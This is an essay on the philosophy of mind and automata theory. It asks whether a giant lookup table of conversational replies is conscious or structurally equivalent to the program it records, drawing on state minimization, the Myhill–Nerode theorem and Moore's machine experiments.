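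Chalmers claims that the right organisation is sufficient for a mind, but not that it is necessary. The Martians in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* talk and act as we do, and Block thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their inner workings differed from ours. So showing that the table lacks the program's organisation is not enough to show that it isn't conscious. The critic must also argue that consciousness needs some rich organisation of interacting parts, and that the table has none. That is plausible, since the table only extends a record and fetches an entry, but Chalmers's definition doesn't establish it.

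The definition also has a gap, which Chalmers pointed out himself. A system can pass the test with nothing like the program's organisation. One such system has three components, each holding a string of symbols. At every step, each component replaces its string with the three old strings joined together, followed by the new input. Every component then contains a complete record of the previous state, so we can interpret each one as having whatever value the program requires. The strings roughly triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times longer than at the start.

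Chalmers thought such a system should not count. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the components to be causally relevant, but he could not state either condition exactly. He was reassured that the system would almost immediately become too large for the universe, but the humongous table is also too large, so critics can't dismiss the system on those grounds here. The ordinary table, with its single record, still fails his test. But Moravec's defenders could appeal to the enlarged version, and the critic would then have to rely on a condition that nobody has yet spelled out.

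### Corbin's demand for local causes

Lee Corbin required something similar, which he called "microcausality". In the Game of Life, a glider is a small pattern that moves across the board. As Corbin described it in April 2001, a glider moves because it was at an exact location one generation earlier, and nothing elsewhere on the board affects it. A pulse travels along a nerve fibre in much the same way, because of the voltage at almost the same spot an instant before. A machine that turns the whole board into an address and fetches the next board from a table has none of these local causal links, because each square of the new board depends on the whole of the old one.

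Corbin meant "local" only to exclude influences from elsewhere on the board. He did not mean close together in space, which would be an arbitrary requirement. He imagined sending some of his brain's signals on a detour through the Andromeda galaxy while the rest of his brain waited in stasis, and thought that he would never notice. He would also have allowed a roomful of people to take over part of the board for a few generations and work out the squares by hand.

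Even so, a strict version would rule out too much. A conscious program on an ordinary computer keeps its data in scattered places and brings them to a processor when needed. Chalmers gave the example of virtual memory, in which a value can move while a pointer tracks its location. Programs also often use small lookup tables. Yudkowsky gave the example of a 10,000-entry table for multiplying any two numbers up to 100, and it would be strange if a conscious program stopped being conscious because it used one.

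At the level of circuits, even a giant lookup consists of local causes, since each switch responds to the switches connected to it. But these causes don't connect one part of Martha's thinking with another. The test is therefore whether each part depends on the right other parts, and locality adds little to Chalmers's requirement.

In April 2008, Corbin explained why he had abandoned strict functionalism many years earlier. He could see no other way to avoid either believing in "platonia", a realm of possible minds like Moravec's, or dismissing ordinary moral concern about other people's suffering. He therefore denied that looking up the next state is genuine computation. This explains why he wanted the table not to be conscious, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

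The table Corbin described in 2008 was a transition table, not a history table like Finney's. For a Life board of a trillion squares by a trillion, each address is 10^24 bits long. Corbin worried that the address was too much like the board, because a simple program could unpack it and apply the rules of Life. So he scrambled the addresses with a perfect hash, a function that gives every state a different address but hides any resemblance between the state and its address. Nobody could then calculate the next state from the address without first undoing the scrambling.

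Stuart Armstrong, another participant in the discussion, suggested measuring the effect of the scrambling by the length of the shortest description of the rule. In his example, the states are polynomials and each step reduces the degree by one, as differentiation does. This rule takes one line to state. After the scrambling, you can't tell an entry's degree without undoing the hash, so a description of the rule has to include a description of the hash, which Armstrong assumed to be as long as possible.

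The hash helps Corbin's argument less than he hoped, because it changes where the machine finds each state but not the states themselves or their order. On a display, the gliders would crawl exactly as before. Someone who thinks the right sequence of states is enough for a mind will not care about the addresses, and someone who thinks the parts of one state must cause the parts of the next could already object to the table without the hash. Armstrong's measure also concerns the length of a rule's description, not what causes what. If a short program can scramble the addresses, the scrambling has a short description, however messy the addresses look.

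Corbin's table may even pass Chalmers's test, because the squares of the board are separate regions and every combination of squares leads to the right next combination. Whether fetching a stored board is the right kind of cause depends on the unwritten condition about uniform mechanisms. The history table has a weaker case because it contains only remarks and replies, while Corbin's table goes through the program's states one after another, each written out in full. A person could therefore accept that Corbin's table is conscious and still deny that Finney's is.

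### A channel into the past

Tracing the table's replies to whoever made them avoids all these questions about components. Yudkowsky had written that he could prove that a giant lookup table would work as well as a mind without being one. Finney replied in 1997 with his telephone comparison, in which the mind is at the other end of the line. He wrote that the person the visitor imagines "doesn't exist now, but it did exist in the past". On this view the table doesn't threaten Turing's test, because the visitor detects real intelligence and is mistaken only about where it is.

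Block had made a similar comparison with a two-way radio, but he noticed that the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question before answering it, whereas nothing the visitor types into the table reaches the people who thought up its replies. The table can also keep producing replies after those people die, while a radio goes silent if the person at the other end dies.

There is a partial answer for Finney's table, because the program that made it once received exactly the visitor's words. Suppose the visitor types that her dog died this morning and the table sends a kind reply. If the program was conscious, the kindness was real, but it occurred during the recording, in response to a machine that was working through every possible remark, and there was no dog. Likewise, if she insults the table, she hurts nobody now, unlike a caller who insults someone over the telephone.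 Any hurt occurred when the program first received those words, and it would have occurred even if she had been polite.

The visitor would therefore be doing the same thing even if the program that produced the table's answers had stopped running centuries ago. The table would then be like a collection of letters from a dead friend that includes a reply to anything the visitor might write back. This comparison is coherent, and most people would agree that letters are not conscious. But it depends on letters doing no more than preserving what someone wrote, and Moravec asked whether that is still true of a table that can answer anything.

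Block's own machine raises a different problem. Its programmers may invent Aunt Bertha, in which case the person the visitor imagines never existed. The programmers were conscious, but when the machine outputs "I miss my late husband", there may never have been anyone who missed him. The visitor could have the same conversation with a table recorded from a real person. Whether the replies come from a past mind or a fictional one depends on how the table was made, which she cannot find out by talking to it.

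### Where the good sense came from

Yudkowsky later turned the telephone comparison into a general method. He argued that because sensible talk is extremely improbable, we should ask how it came about when a table produces it. For example, someone who filled in the six entries of the two-second history table for Turing's wheel by tossing a coin would have one chance in 64 of getting them all right. The chance for the twenty-second table is one in 2^2,097,150, and for a table that could hold a conversation it would be far smaller.

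Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* imagines a philosopher trying to build a table that talks about consciousness with no consciousness behind it. The philosopher first supposes that somebody computed the table from a specification of a human brain. In that case the talk comes from a conscious algorithm, and the table only relays it, as a mobile phone relays a caller's words. The philosopher next supposes that a quantum device generated the table at random. But nearly all possible tables talk nonsense. If something picked this one because it talked like a human, the picker was probably conscious, and the table is again relaying talk that comes from a conscious source.

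Finally, the philosopher insists that somebody drew the right table by pure luck. Yudkowsky replied that the table's source is now the philosopher, a conscious person who specified the result he wanted. This is a fair reply if the table is only imagined, since the philosopher had to choose a sensible one for his story. Yudkowsky accepted that it doesn't apply to a table that really did arise by chance. He wrote that, in his opinion, such a table would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

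He also wrote that he could not recall anyone claiming that a lookup table is conscious. Moravec had made that claim on the Everything List nine years earlier, and a reader commented under the post that he had no problem with the idea.

The method is better at explaining where talk about consciousness comes from than at showing which things are conscious. If someone copies Martha's program onto a second computer, the copy's improbable good sense comes from the original, but a functionalist will say that the copy is conscious if the original is. Human good sense goes back to natural selection, which is not conscious, and nobody concludes from this that people aren't conscious. Block said something similar about machines: if we ever built an intelligent one, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own and not our parents'. So finding a mind in the table's past doesn't show that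 the table lacks one.

Yudkowsky stated a more modest conclusion, that if you trace talk about consciousness back to its source, you will generally find consciousness somewhere. He gave the example of a chatbot that may not be conscious itself but remixes what conscious people have written on the subject.

### A table that nobody made

The table produced by luck separates the two arguments. Two tables could have identical entries even though one was recorded from Martha's program and the other came from an extremely lucky series of coin tosses. A visitor to the recorded table is in contact with Martha's past, but no mind elsewhere explains the lucky table's replies. Anyone who relies only on the telephone comparison therefore has no reason yet to deny that the lucky table has a mind of its own. To deny it, they have to turn to how the table works, as both Block and Yudkowsky did.

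An argument from the table's workings applies equally to both tables. If looking up entries isn't enough for consciousness, neither table is conscious, whether the author is alive, long dead or imaginary. This makes it the stronger argument against a conscious table, even though the condition it relies on has not been fully worked out.

The telephone comparison is more useful on the question of isomorphism. A telephone reproduces everything the caller says without sharing the structure of the caller's brain. Similarly, recording every reply guarantees that the table will behave like the program, so the match in behaviour is not by itself a sign that they share a structure, though they may still share one. The recorded table and the lucky one are the same machine, entry for entry, so either both are isomorphic to Martha's program or neither is, and we can't tell which from how they were made.

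## What identical behaviour proves about structure

Martha's program is far too big to write out, so it helps to settle the question of structure on a program small enough to check by hand. This one reads 0s and 1s, one at a time. After each digit, it reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It also keeps a private counter, its "mood", which starts at 0 and moves to 1, then 2, then back to 0 as the digits come in. The mood is just the length of the input modulo 3, and it never affects a report. (Nobody thinks that this counter feels anything.)

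The program has six states, because either parity can occur with any of the three moods. A 0 keeps the parity and a 1 flips it, and either input advances the mood by one. If someone types 1, 0, 1, the program reports "odd", "odd", "even", while its mood goes to 1, then 2, then back to 0.

A history table for this program with a horizon of three digits has 14 replies. As a tree, it has 15 nodes, one for each reply plus a starting node, which has no reply because no one has typed anything yet. The program's six states can't be matched one-to-one with 15 nodes, so the program and its table are not isomorphic.

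That answer is too easy, though. A defender of Moravec could reply that most of the 15 nodes are redundant, as one of lamp C's two dark states was, and that removing the redundancy would leave the program's own structure. We can use the theory of state machines to work out exactly what would be left.

### Which states are equivalent

Two states are equivalent if every sequence of future inputs produces the same outputs from both, regardless of how the machine reached them. *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) describes this in terms of a state's future, the set of input sequences the machine would accept from that state. The paper's machines only accept or reject, but the idea also applies to machines with any outputs.

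In the example, "even, mood 0" and "even, mood 1" are equivalent, since the reports depend only on parity. "Even, mood 0" and "odd, mood 0" are not, because typing a single 0 produces the report "even" from the first and "odd" from the second.

Nobody can check every possible future one by one. The mathematician Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* gives a method that avoids this. It was published in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, the collection whose preface used the lookup table as an objection to Turing. The method first groups the states by the outputs they give on the next input. It then splits a group whenever some input takes two of its members into different groups, and repeats this until a round splits nothing, since another round would start from the same groups and split nothing either.

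The first round divides our six states into two groups, the three even states and the three odd ones. Neither group splits in the next round, because a 0 takes every even state to an even state, a 1 takes every even state to an odd one, and the odd states behave just as uniformly. The method therefore ends with two groups.

### The minimal machine

We can now build a new machine with one state for each group. We first drop any state that no input history can reach, as Peyrière (2021) does in *Moore machines duality*, because such a state is useless. Our program has no unreachable states, although it takes three digits to reach "odd, mood 0".

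The new machine only makes sense if each input takes all the members of a group to the same group. To see that it does, suppose that s and t are equivalent, but that input a takes them to two states that some later sequence w would tell apart. Then a followed by w would tell s and t apart, so they were not equivalent after all. Equivalent states also give the same output on a. Writing [s] for the group that contains s, the new machine's rules are

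δ([s], a) = [δ(s, a)] and λ([s], a) = λ(s, a).

These are the two equations for a homomorphism, so merging the states does not change the behaviour. In the example, the merged machine has two states, Even and Odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 keeps it the same.

No machine with the same behaviour has fewer states than the merged one, and any machine with equally few is isomorphic to it. Both facts follow from comparing the merged machine with a rival that has the same behaviour:

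1. Suppose two histories, u and v, leave the rival in the same state. It will then respond identically to whatever comes next.
2. The merged machine has the same behaviour, so it must also respond identically after u and after v. This means that u and v leave it in equivalent states.
3. The merged machine has no two different states that are equivalent, because we merged them all. So u and v leave it in the same state.
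4. Each state that the rival can reach therefore corresponds to exactly one merged state, the one that the same histories lead to. Some history leads to every merged state, so each has at least one partner, and the rival has at least as many states.
5. If the rival has exactly as many states, the correspondence is one-to-one. It pairs the starting states, since both follow the empty history. It preserves transitions, since we can add the same input to the history on both sides, and it preserves outputs because the behaviour is the same.

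The merged machine is therefore the *minimal machine* for this behaviour, and it is unique up to isomorphism. In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a general form of this result, now called the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It groups histories instead of states, putting two histories in the same class if the outputs match after every possible continuation. The minimal machine has one state for each class, so if there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine has that behaviour.

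The minimal machine depends only on behaviour, so someone who had the full set of replies but had never seen the program could construct it. Berstel and colleagues describe several very different methods for finding it. One, by Janusz Brzozowski, reverses all the transitions, makes the result deterministic, then repeats both steps. Because the minimal machine is unique, all the methods produce the same one.

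### From the history tree to two states

The tree, the program and the minimal machine all give the same reports, at least for the first three digits. We can map the tree to the program as Chalmers did, by sending each history to the state the program would be in after it. *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) calls this the reachability map. We can then map the program to the minimal machine by sending each state to its group.

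| Nodes of the tree | State of the program | State of the minimal machine |
|---|---|---|
| start, 000, 011, 101, 110 | even, mood 0 | Even |
| 0 | even, mood 1 | Even |
| 00, 11 | even, mood 2 | Even |
| 001, 010, 100, 111 | odd, mood 0 | Odd |
| 1 | odd, mood 1 | Odd |
| 01, 10 | odd, mood 2 | Odd |

Each mapping, from left to right, discards some information. The histories 01 and 10 are different nodes, but the program ends in the same state after both, so its state doesn't record which digit came first. The minimal machine's state doesn't record the mood either.

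*Automata Minimization* (Colcombet and Petrişan, 2017) shows that every behaviour has a chain of this kind. The chain starts with a machine that has a separate state for every possible input history. This machine is the history tree without a horizon, and it maps to every other machine with that behaviour. The chain ends with a machine whose states are complete futures, each specifying the reply to any inputs that might follow. We get the minimal machine by sending each history to its future and keeping only the futures that some history reaches.

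The mappings go from the table to the program and from the program to the minimal machine, but mappings in the opposite direction need not exist. A homomorphism from our program to the tree would have to send "odd, mood 2" to both node 01 and node 10, which is impossible.

The table matches the program state for state in the special case where the program also keeps a complete record of everything anyone has typed. Different histories then always leave the program in different states, so its state diagram is the same tree as the table's. A conscious program with perfect memory could be like this. Finney is therefore right, for whole states, that an isomorphism is possible but not guaranteed.

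The tree maps onto the program's moods even though the table contains no moods. As with Martha's private thoughts, someone would have to run the program to find out that node 01 corresponds to mood 2.

### Many programs give the same table

We could just as well have given the program a mood that counts modulo 5, and it would then have ten states. With a mood that counts modulo k it would have 2k states, and without a mood it would have two. All of these programs produce exactly the same history table at every horizon, so we can't tell from the table which program it came from.

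Many programs can produce the same table of replies, so no method of reading the table could determine which program produced it. Moravec's mapping from the table back to the program therefore can't recover the original. From a complete set of replies, we can recover the minimal machine, a program that would have produced the same table but may differ from the one that did.

Neither the three-mood program nor the five-mood program is a simplification of the other. After five 0s, the five-mood program is back in its starting state. A homomorphism to the three-mood program would have to map that state to the three-mood program's starting state, but after five 0s the three-mood program is in mood 2. The same argument with three 0s rules out a homomorphism in the other direction. The two programs do share a simplification, since both map onto the two-state machine. Identical behaviour guarantees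 only that two systems have a common simplification, so they need not be isomorphic.

Moravec came close to this in 1991 when he remarked on merging the nodes of a forgetful machine's tree. Programmers do something similar when they store a list of words as a tree of letters. "Walking" and "talking" continue identically after the first letter, so their branches can share the rest. Berstel and colleagues report that this kind of merging is important in practice for storing such lists.

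But matching replies let us merge nodes that leave the program in different states. Our program discards the order of the digits and stores the length modulo 3. If we merged only the nodes that leave the program in the same state, we would stop at six states, but nothing in the table indicates that we should. Nodes 0 and 00 have the same future replies, even though the program's mood is 1 after the first and 2 after the second. Merging every pair of nodes with matching future replies leaves two states and no mood, and someone who stops sooner has no reason to stop at six instead of ten.

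### Where the table runs out

We have mostly ignored the horizon so far. In the table for three digits, eight of the 15 nodes are on the last level and have no branches. We can still match each of them to a state of the program, but we can't check that the next step agrees, because the table has no next step. The mapping from the table to the program is therefore only a partial homomorphism, whose equations hold wherever the table has an entry.

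The example supports Bruno Marchal's objection that a finite table is "almost everywhere false". There are 2,097,150 possible histories of up to twenty digits, and our table has a reply for 14 of them, or about one in 150,000. Marchal did not object to an infinite table, which he said could easily simulate any Turing machine. He also considered the reply that a person might never notice the difference within a lifetime, and answered that this might be true, but he didn't know whether his lifetime was finite.

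We could repair the mismatch by giving the program a horizon too, so that it goes silent after three digits. It then behaves exactly like the table, but it has to keep track of how many digits are left. If we treat silence as an output and merge the table's equivalent nodes, we get a starting state, an even and an odd state after one digit, another even and odd state after two, and a finished state. The total of six matches the original program only by coincidence. A horizon of 100 digits would require 200 states, while the endless even-or-odd machine needs two, so almost all of the structure in the merged table is a countdown that the original program lacked.

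We could instead treat the missing entries as unknown and look for the smallest machine that fits the entries we have. With a horizon of two digits, the smallest machines that fit have two states, and there are four of them. The table shows what the machine outputs in its second state, but not where it goes from there. It could go to either state on a 0 and to either on a 1. A horizon of three digits rules out all but the right one.

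Even so, a slightly larger machine can match every entry and go wrong later. This one has three states and starts in P:

| State now | Input: 0 | Input: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P | stay at P, report "even" | go to Q, report "odd" |
| Q | go to R, report "odd" | go to P, report "even" |
| R | stay at R, report "odd" | go to Q, report "even" |

It agrees with our program on all 14 histories of up to three digits and on 14 of the 16 histories of four digits. It gets 1010 and 1011 wrong because after 1, 0, 1 it is in Q, where it behaves as if it had received an odd number of 1s.

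### How long an input separates two machines

*Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives a limit on how long an input we might need to tell apart two machines that accept or reject their input. If the machines have m and n states and ever give different answers, they do so on some input of length at most m + n − 2. No lower limit holds in general.

The verdict of these machines depends on the state they are in, so an observer gets one before typing anything. Finney's table doesn't reply until the visitor has spoken, and the state machines here produce an output only when they take a step, so the limit for them is one higher, at m + n − 1.

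We can derive both limits with Moore's method. We pool the m + n states of both machines and group together those that the inputs so far haven't separated. If outputs come only on steps, all the states start in one group. Looking one input further ahead either splits at least one group or ends the process, so if groups are still splitting at k inputs, there are at least k + 1 groups. There can't be more groups than states, so m + n − 1 inputs are enough to separate every pair of states that can be separated at all. If outputs belong to states, the pool starts in two groups, accepting and rejecting, so m + n − 2 inputs are enough. By the same reasoning, *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) shows that in a single accept-or-reject machine with n states, an input of length n − 2 is enough to separate any two states that differ.

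The bell counter that rings on every fourth press has four states, while a box that never rings needs only one. Telling them apart takes four presses, which matches the limit of 1 + 4 − 1. The three-state machine above first differs from the two-state one on the fourth digit, which matches the limit of 2 + 3 − 1. The limit is one lower when outputs belong to states, as in Turing's wheel, whose lamp is lit at position 3. If the wheel starts from position 1, it takes two clicks to distinguish it from a lamp that is always dark, which matches the limit of 1 + 3 − 2. In the clocked tree that Moravec described in 1999, each node carries its own output, so the lower limit applies if the observer can see the first node's output before typing.

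This partly supports Moravec. If we knew that the original program had no more than six states, a table with a horizon of 11 digits and 4,094 entries would be enough to determine everything it could ever report, because two such programs that agree on every input of up to 11 digits also agree on all longer inputs. Without a known limit on the program's size, no finite table is enough.

Engineers face the same problem when they test a device they can't open. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) describes the standard version, in which the tester has a complete design and a black box, and knows only the maximum number of states the box could have. Suppose the design is the two-state even-or-odd machine and the box has at most six states. The tester begins each test by typing either nothing or a 1, which should put the box in one or the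 other of the design's two states. The tester then types one of the 32 possible sequences of five digits, followed by one more digit to find out the parity. There are 64 such tests, and the longest has seven digits, which is again 2 + 6 − 1. The middle sequences are unavoidable, and their number doubles with each extra state the box might have. Our program with a mood passes all 64 tests because its reports are always right. The tester proves that its behaviour is correct without learning that it has six states.

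For a program of any real size, these limits are enormous. Turing put the Manchester computer at about 2^165,000 states. Telling apart two machines that large might take an input of nearly 2^165,001 steps, but a century has only about 3 × 10^12 of Moravec's millisecond ticks. A difference could stay hidden for a century in a much smaller machine too. A 42-bit counter can count every millisecond of a century, so a program with one could say everything Martha would say for a hundred years and then start responding as someone else would.

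Most machines are far from the worst case. Berstel and colleagues report that for nearly all randomly chosen machines, Moore's method finishes within a number of rounds that is about the logarithm of the number of states. For a machine with 2^165,000 states, that is about 165,000 rounds, using base 2. But people don't write programs at random, and a program that does something new after a fixed time is ordinary.

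### Four things that "isomorphic" could mean

People often say that two programs are "really the same" without saying in what respect. Suppose, for example, that two people each have to sort a hand of cards, and both hands run 4, 3, 2, 1.

One of them uses insertion sort. She takes the cards one at a time and moves each leftwards past the higher cards already in place, which takes six comparisons for this hand. The other uses merge sort. He sorts the first two cards and the last two, then combines the pairs by repeatedly taking the lower of the two front cards, which takes four comparisons. They will finish with the same result for any hand, so they compute the same *input-output function*.

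If each comparison counts as a step, however, the two people have different *state graphs* (diagrams of all the states and the transitions between them). One takes six steps to sort this hand and the other takes four, so no one-to-one matching of their states can preserve the transitions. But if a whole sort counts as one step, neither person has to remember anything from one hand to the next, so each is a one-state machine and the two are trivially isomorphic.

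The same choice affects the conversation puzzle, where a step is one remark and one reply, or one tick if the machine runs on a clock. The state graph omits whatever the program does between receiving a remark and answering it. If consciousness depends on what happens during that time, even isomorphic state graphs would leave out what matters.

The bell counter and the single dial had the same state graph but different arrangements of components, and the same can happen with sorting. A third person could follow insertion sort without ever moving a card. He writes a single number on a slip of paper to represent the current order of the cards and the stage he has reached, and after each step he replaces it with the next number from a list. His numbers correspond one-to-one with the first person's situations, but his slip has no separate parts corresponding to her four cards.

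Finally, two programs can match in all of these respects and still differ in their *source code*, because two programmers can write the same loop in different ways.

| Pair | Input-output function | State graph | Components | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort and merge sort | same | different | different | different |
| Cards in four places and a numbered slip | same | same | different | different |
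| One routine in two wordings | same | same | same | different |
| The program with a mood and its history table | same up to the horizon | different | different | different |

Marchal's message gives an example of a theory that describes programs only by the functions they compute. In denotational semantics, a branch of computer science that gives programs mathematical meanings, the meaning of a factorial program is the infinite set of pairs that begins (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 6). Every correct factorial program has this meaning, and so does an infinite table of factorials. Colcombet and Petrişan instead describe a machine by both its inner computations and its observable behaviour, and recover the behaviour by ignoring the inner computations. By their definition, different machines can have the same behaviour.

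Moravec's claim is true of the input-output function up to the horizon, but the little program with a mood is a counterexample if he meant the state graph.

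## Inner states that no conversation would reveal

The mood counter is artificial, since we designed it never to affect a report. Finney gave more human examples in his July 1999 message. He pointed out that the table omits much of what goes on in a conscious program, such as its emotional states and the answers it considers and rejects. People have kept secrets for their entire lives, and he asked whether anyone could be sure of deducing all the program's private thoughts from its replies to all possible conversations. He suggested that some programs might be "so closemouthed that no conversation could cause them to reveal their secrets". If so, he didn't see how any amount of studying the table could uncover the program's full structure.

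The next day, Standish (1999), a computing specialist on the list, disputed Moravec's remark that people naturally see minds in everyday objects, arguing that the habit may be common without being correct or useful. Moravec wrote about clocks and silences on 2 August, and Finney followed up a day later about Turing machines. None of these messages discusses the secrets.

Moravec's message does imply an answer, however. If the output letters alone determine the table's identity, a thought that could never change a letter is not part of that identity. This leaves open whether such a thought could matter to consciousness. Accepting this answer also means giving up the claim that someone could recover the original program from the table, because treating the thought as irrelevant does not recover it.

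In April 2001, Finney contrasted the huge table with a playback and wrote that the table "does represent the full complexity of the abstract program". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier doubt, though the two are compatible if "complexity" here means only the range of inputs the program can handle.

### Untold and untellable secrets

Suppose a woman hides a theft until she dies. The table covers every possible conversation with her, not only the ones she had. In one, somebody offers her money for the truth, and in another, her accomplice confesses first. If she would let something slip in any of these conversations, the table contains the slip. Finney's observation that people keep secrets for life is therefore evidence that some secrets are never told, but his objection requires secrets that would stay hidden whatever anyone typed.

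We can give the even-or-odd program a third input, the question "How do you feel?" The program answers with its current mood, 0, 1 or 2, and its count and mood stay the same. Histories 0 and 00 had identical futures without the question, but now the program answers 1 after the first and 2 after the second. No two of its six states are equivalent any longer, because the question separates the moods and typing a 0 separates even from odd. If we merge equivalent nodes of an endless table, six remain, and the result is isomorphic to the program, including its mood.

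This works even if the program is not honest. Here are four versions of it:

| Reply to "How do you feel?" | States in the minimal machine |
|---|---|
| the mood | 6 |
| the next mood in the cycle | 6 |
| "good" in mood 0, "bad" in moods 1 and 2 | 6 |
| "fine" in every mood | 2 |

The second version always misreports its mood, but its false answers depend on that mood. Anyone who studied the answers would find three moods that follow one another in a fixed order, and would get only their names wrong. The third version gives the same answer for moods 1 and 2, but typing one more digit and asking again distinguishes them, because mood 2 then changes to mood 0 and the answer becomes "good". Only the last version keeps its mood out of the table, because it gives the same answer in every mood.

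That is a very demanding standard for a person. For a century, Martha would have to answer everything in exactly the words she would have used without the secret. If she changes the subject when someone mentions her sister, but would have kept chatting if she had nothing to hide, the secret has affected her reply. Much of what people do to keep a secret changes their replies in this way. The mood counter proves that programs with untellable states exist, but a program that guards its secrets as people do is probably not one of them.

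Suppose Martha starts every conversation with the same memory of a theft, and nothing ever alters the memory or draws it out. This lifelong secret adds no states to her program, because her states match an innocent Martha's one-to-one, each with the same memory added. As Finney said, nobody could reconstruct the full program from the table, but this secret alone would not prevent an isomorphism of whole states. A mood that comes and goes does prevent it, because the program then has several states where it would otherwise have one.

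### Secrets in code

A secret can also affect a reply without anyone being able to work out the secret from that reply. Suppose Martha's secret is 1011 and her private key is 0110. When someone asks for the secret, she adds the two digit by digit, writing 0 for 1 + 1, and types 1101. A different secret with the same key would have produced a different reply. But a Martha with the secret 0011 and the key 1110 would also type 1101, and each of the 16 possible secrets has a key that produces this reply.

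If she never uses the key for anything else, we can't tell from the table which of these Marthas produced it. We therefore have to compare whole states, the secret together with the key, rather than one item at a time. The table doesn't capture differences between whole states that never affect a reply.

This kind of code is unbreakable only if the key is random and its owner uses it once. Martha can't be sure of using hers only once, because the table's maker starts her program from the same state for every conversation, which gives her the same key each time. If she would encode other numbers on request, then in one conversation the visitor asks her to encode 0000 and she types the key, 0110. A reader of the table can use that reply to decode the secret from the other conversation, although she never gave both replies to the same visitor.

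### Passwords and deadlines

Some programs reveal an inner state only after particular inputs. Suppose the even-or-odd program answers "fine" unless the four inputs just before the question were 1, 1, 0, 1, in which case it gives its true mood. With a horizon of four inputs, the table has 120 replies, all identical to those of the program that always answers "fine". With a horizon of five, it has 363 replies, and exactly one gives the mood.

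A visitor might never find a longer password. A keyboard with 95 symbols allows about 3.6 × 10^39 strings of 20 characters, so a visitor who tried a new one every second for a century would have less than one chance in 10^30 of finding the password. The maker of the table doesn't have to guess it, because the table includes every string that fits within the horizon.

However, the password must be an input that the table accepts. *GAZP vs. GLUT* describes a table for conversations of twenty remarks, each with ten words from the 850-word vocabulary of Basic English. This table would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries, and it would still miss any secret revealed only in response to a word outside that vocabulary.

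A table with a time limit can also miss later behaviour. If Martha will confess after 101 years whatever anyone says, then Finney's table of 100-year conversations contains no trace of the confession. The confession is still part of her behaviour, and a longer table would include it. Marchal compared a table's failures after its time limit to a friend's brain tumour or Alzheimer's disease. The buggy behaviour would disappoint him whatever caused it.

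Because of the hundred-year limit, some secrets also stay hidden even though they have no set date for being revealed. Nobody has time to ask about a thought Martha has in the last second of the hundredth year. If she confides a thought only after five more years of acquaintance, no conversation within the limit will reveal such thoughts from the last five years.

The ten-second table that Mazer imagined is an extreme case. Given an hour, someone could ask him about much of what the ten seconds left out. His example supports the claim that short conversations leave things out, but it doesn't show that a table with a longer horizon would leave anything out.

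### Answers considered and rejected

Finney's rejected answers are harder to classify. Suppose a visitor asks Martha to suggest a colour for a front door. She thinks of red, decides against it, types "blue", and then forgets about red altogether. The thought of red began and ended between the visitor's question and her reply. The table leaves out rejected answers of this kind, but so does a state graph of Martha's own program if each step is a whole exchange.

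Suppose instead that she keeps red in mind and types "red" when the visitor asks for a second suggestion. The rejected answer has now affected a later reply, which the table contains. But a program that thought of red only at the second request would have typed the same two words. We can therefore infer from the table that after the first exchange the program had whatever it needed to arrive at red, but not that it had already considered red.

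The same goes for a mood that the program reports truthfully. A program that kept a plain record of the digits and worked out its mood only when asked would give exactly the same answers as one that updated its mood at every digit. So even when a program would reveal a private thought, we can't tell from its replies whether it had the thought all along or put it together in order to answer. Finney asked whether we could deduce every private thought from the replies, and this gives him a second reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on the program keeping secrets.

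### What Moore's experimenter can find out

Edward Moore's 1956 paper, the source of the method for splitting groups of states, is about how an experimenter can investigate a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs, without looking inside.

Moore showed that for some machines, no experiment on a single copy can reveal which state the machine started in, even when no two of its states are equivalent. Any input that separates some of the states destroys the evidence needed to separate others. He compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

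A secretive program could work the same way. Suppose it has two secrets, tells each visitor whichever one they ask for first, and never reveals the other. No visitor will ever learn both, but the table contains both, because one recorded conversation begins with a request for one secret and another begins with a request for the other. To record every conversation, the maker has to start the program afresh each time, which is equivalent to having an unlimited supply of copies.

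Moore proved another limit that extra copies don't remove. For any experiment on any machine, however many copies it uses, there are other machines that would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the original. One such machine imitates the original for as long as the longest run in the experiment and then behaves differently, like the program that counted out a century before it changed. Finney's table is an experiment of this kind, with a longest run of 100 years.

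The experimenter can rule out such impostors if they know in advance the maximum number of states the machine could have. In our earlier example, a horizon of 11 digits was enough because the machine had at most six states. Moore also showed that, given such a limit, the experimenter can identify the machine from a single copy if it can get from any state to any other and has no two equivalent states.

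An infinite table needs no limit on the number of states, because an impostor could differ from the program only after the table ends, and an infinite table has no end. But neither an infinite table nor a known maximum number of states helps us distinguish equivalent states, which Moore excluded from his result about identification. Without the question about feelings, we still couldn't tell the three-mood program from the five-mood one. This is the part of Finney's objection that still holds for a table of every possible conversation, however long.

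### Reply times, energy and opening the box

So far we have counted only text as output, but an observer could also time the program. At one second per comparison, for example, they could tell the six-step insertion sort from the four-step merge sort. Likewise, if the even-or-odd program took slightly longer to report in mood 2, the delay would reveal the mood. A state that is untellable from text alone can therefore be tellable when time also counts as output. In practice, attackers have recovered secret keys from computer chips by timing their operations and by measuring the power they draw.

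But timing doesn't help the visitor detect the table, because the table can include it. Finney suggested on 3 August 1999 that each entry could contain a time delay, much like McDermott's later timings. The index can include the visitor's pauses, as with Moravec's timestamps. In June 1999, Yudkowsky described a table whose inputs arrived over a network cable and included the delays between them. This enlarged table would preserve the slow reports in mood 2 and the difference between the two ways of sorting.

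A delay can only slow the table down, so each lookup has to be at least as fast as the program. The thought experiment assumes this by ignoring where the entries are stored. If the entries had physical locations, Moravec's clocked tree would fall behind almost immediately. Light travels about 300 km in a one-millisecond tick, so every node reachable in d ticks has to lie within 300d km of the start. That volume grows with the cube of d, while the number of nodes at that depth is 256^d. Even with one node in every cubic Planck length, the nodes would no longer fit by the 53rd tick.

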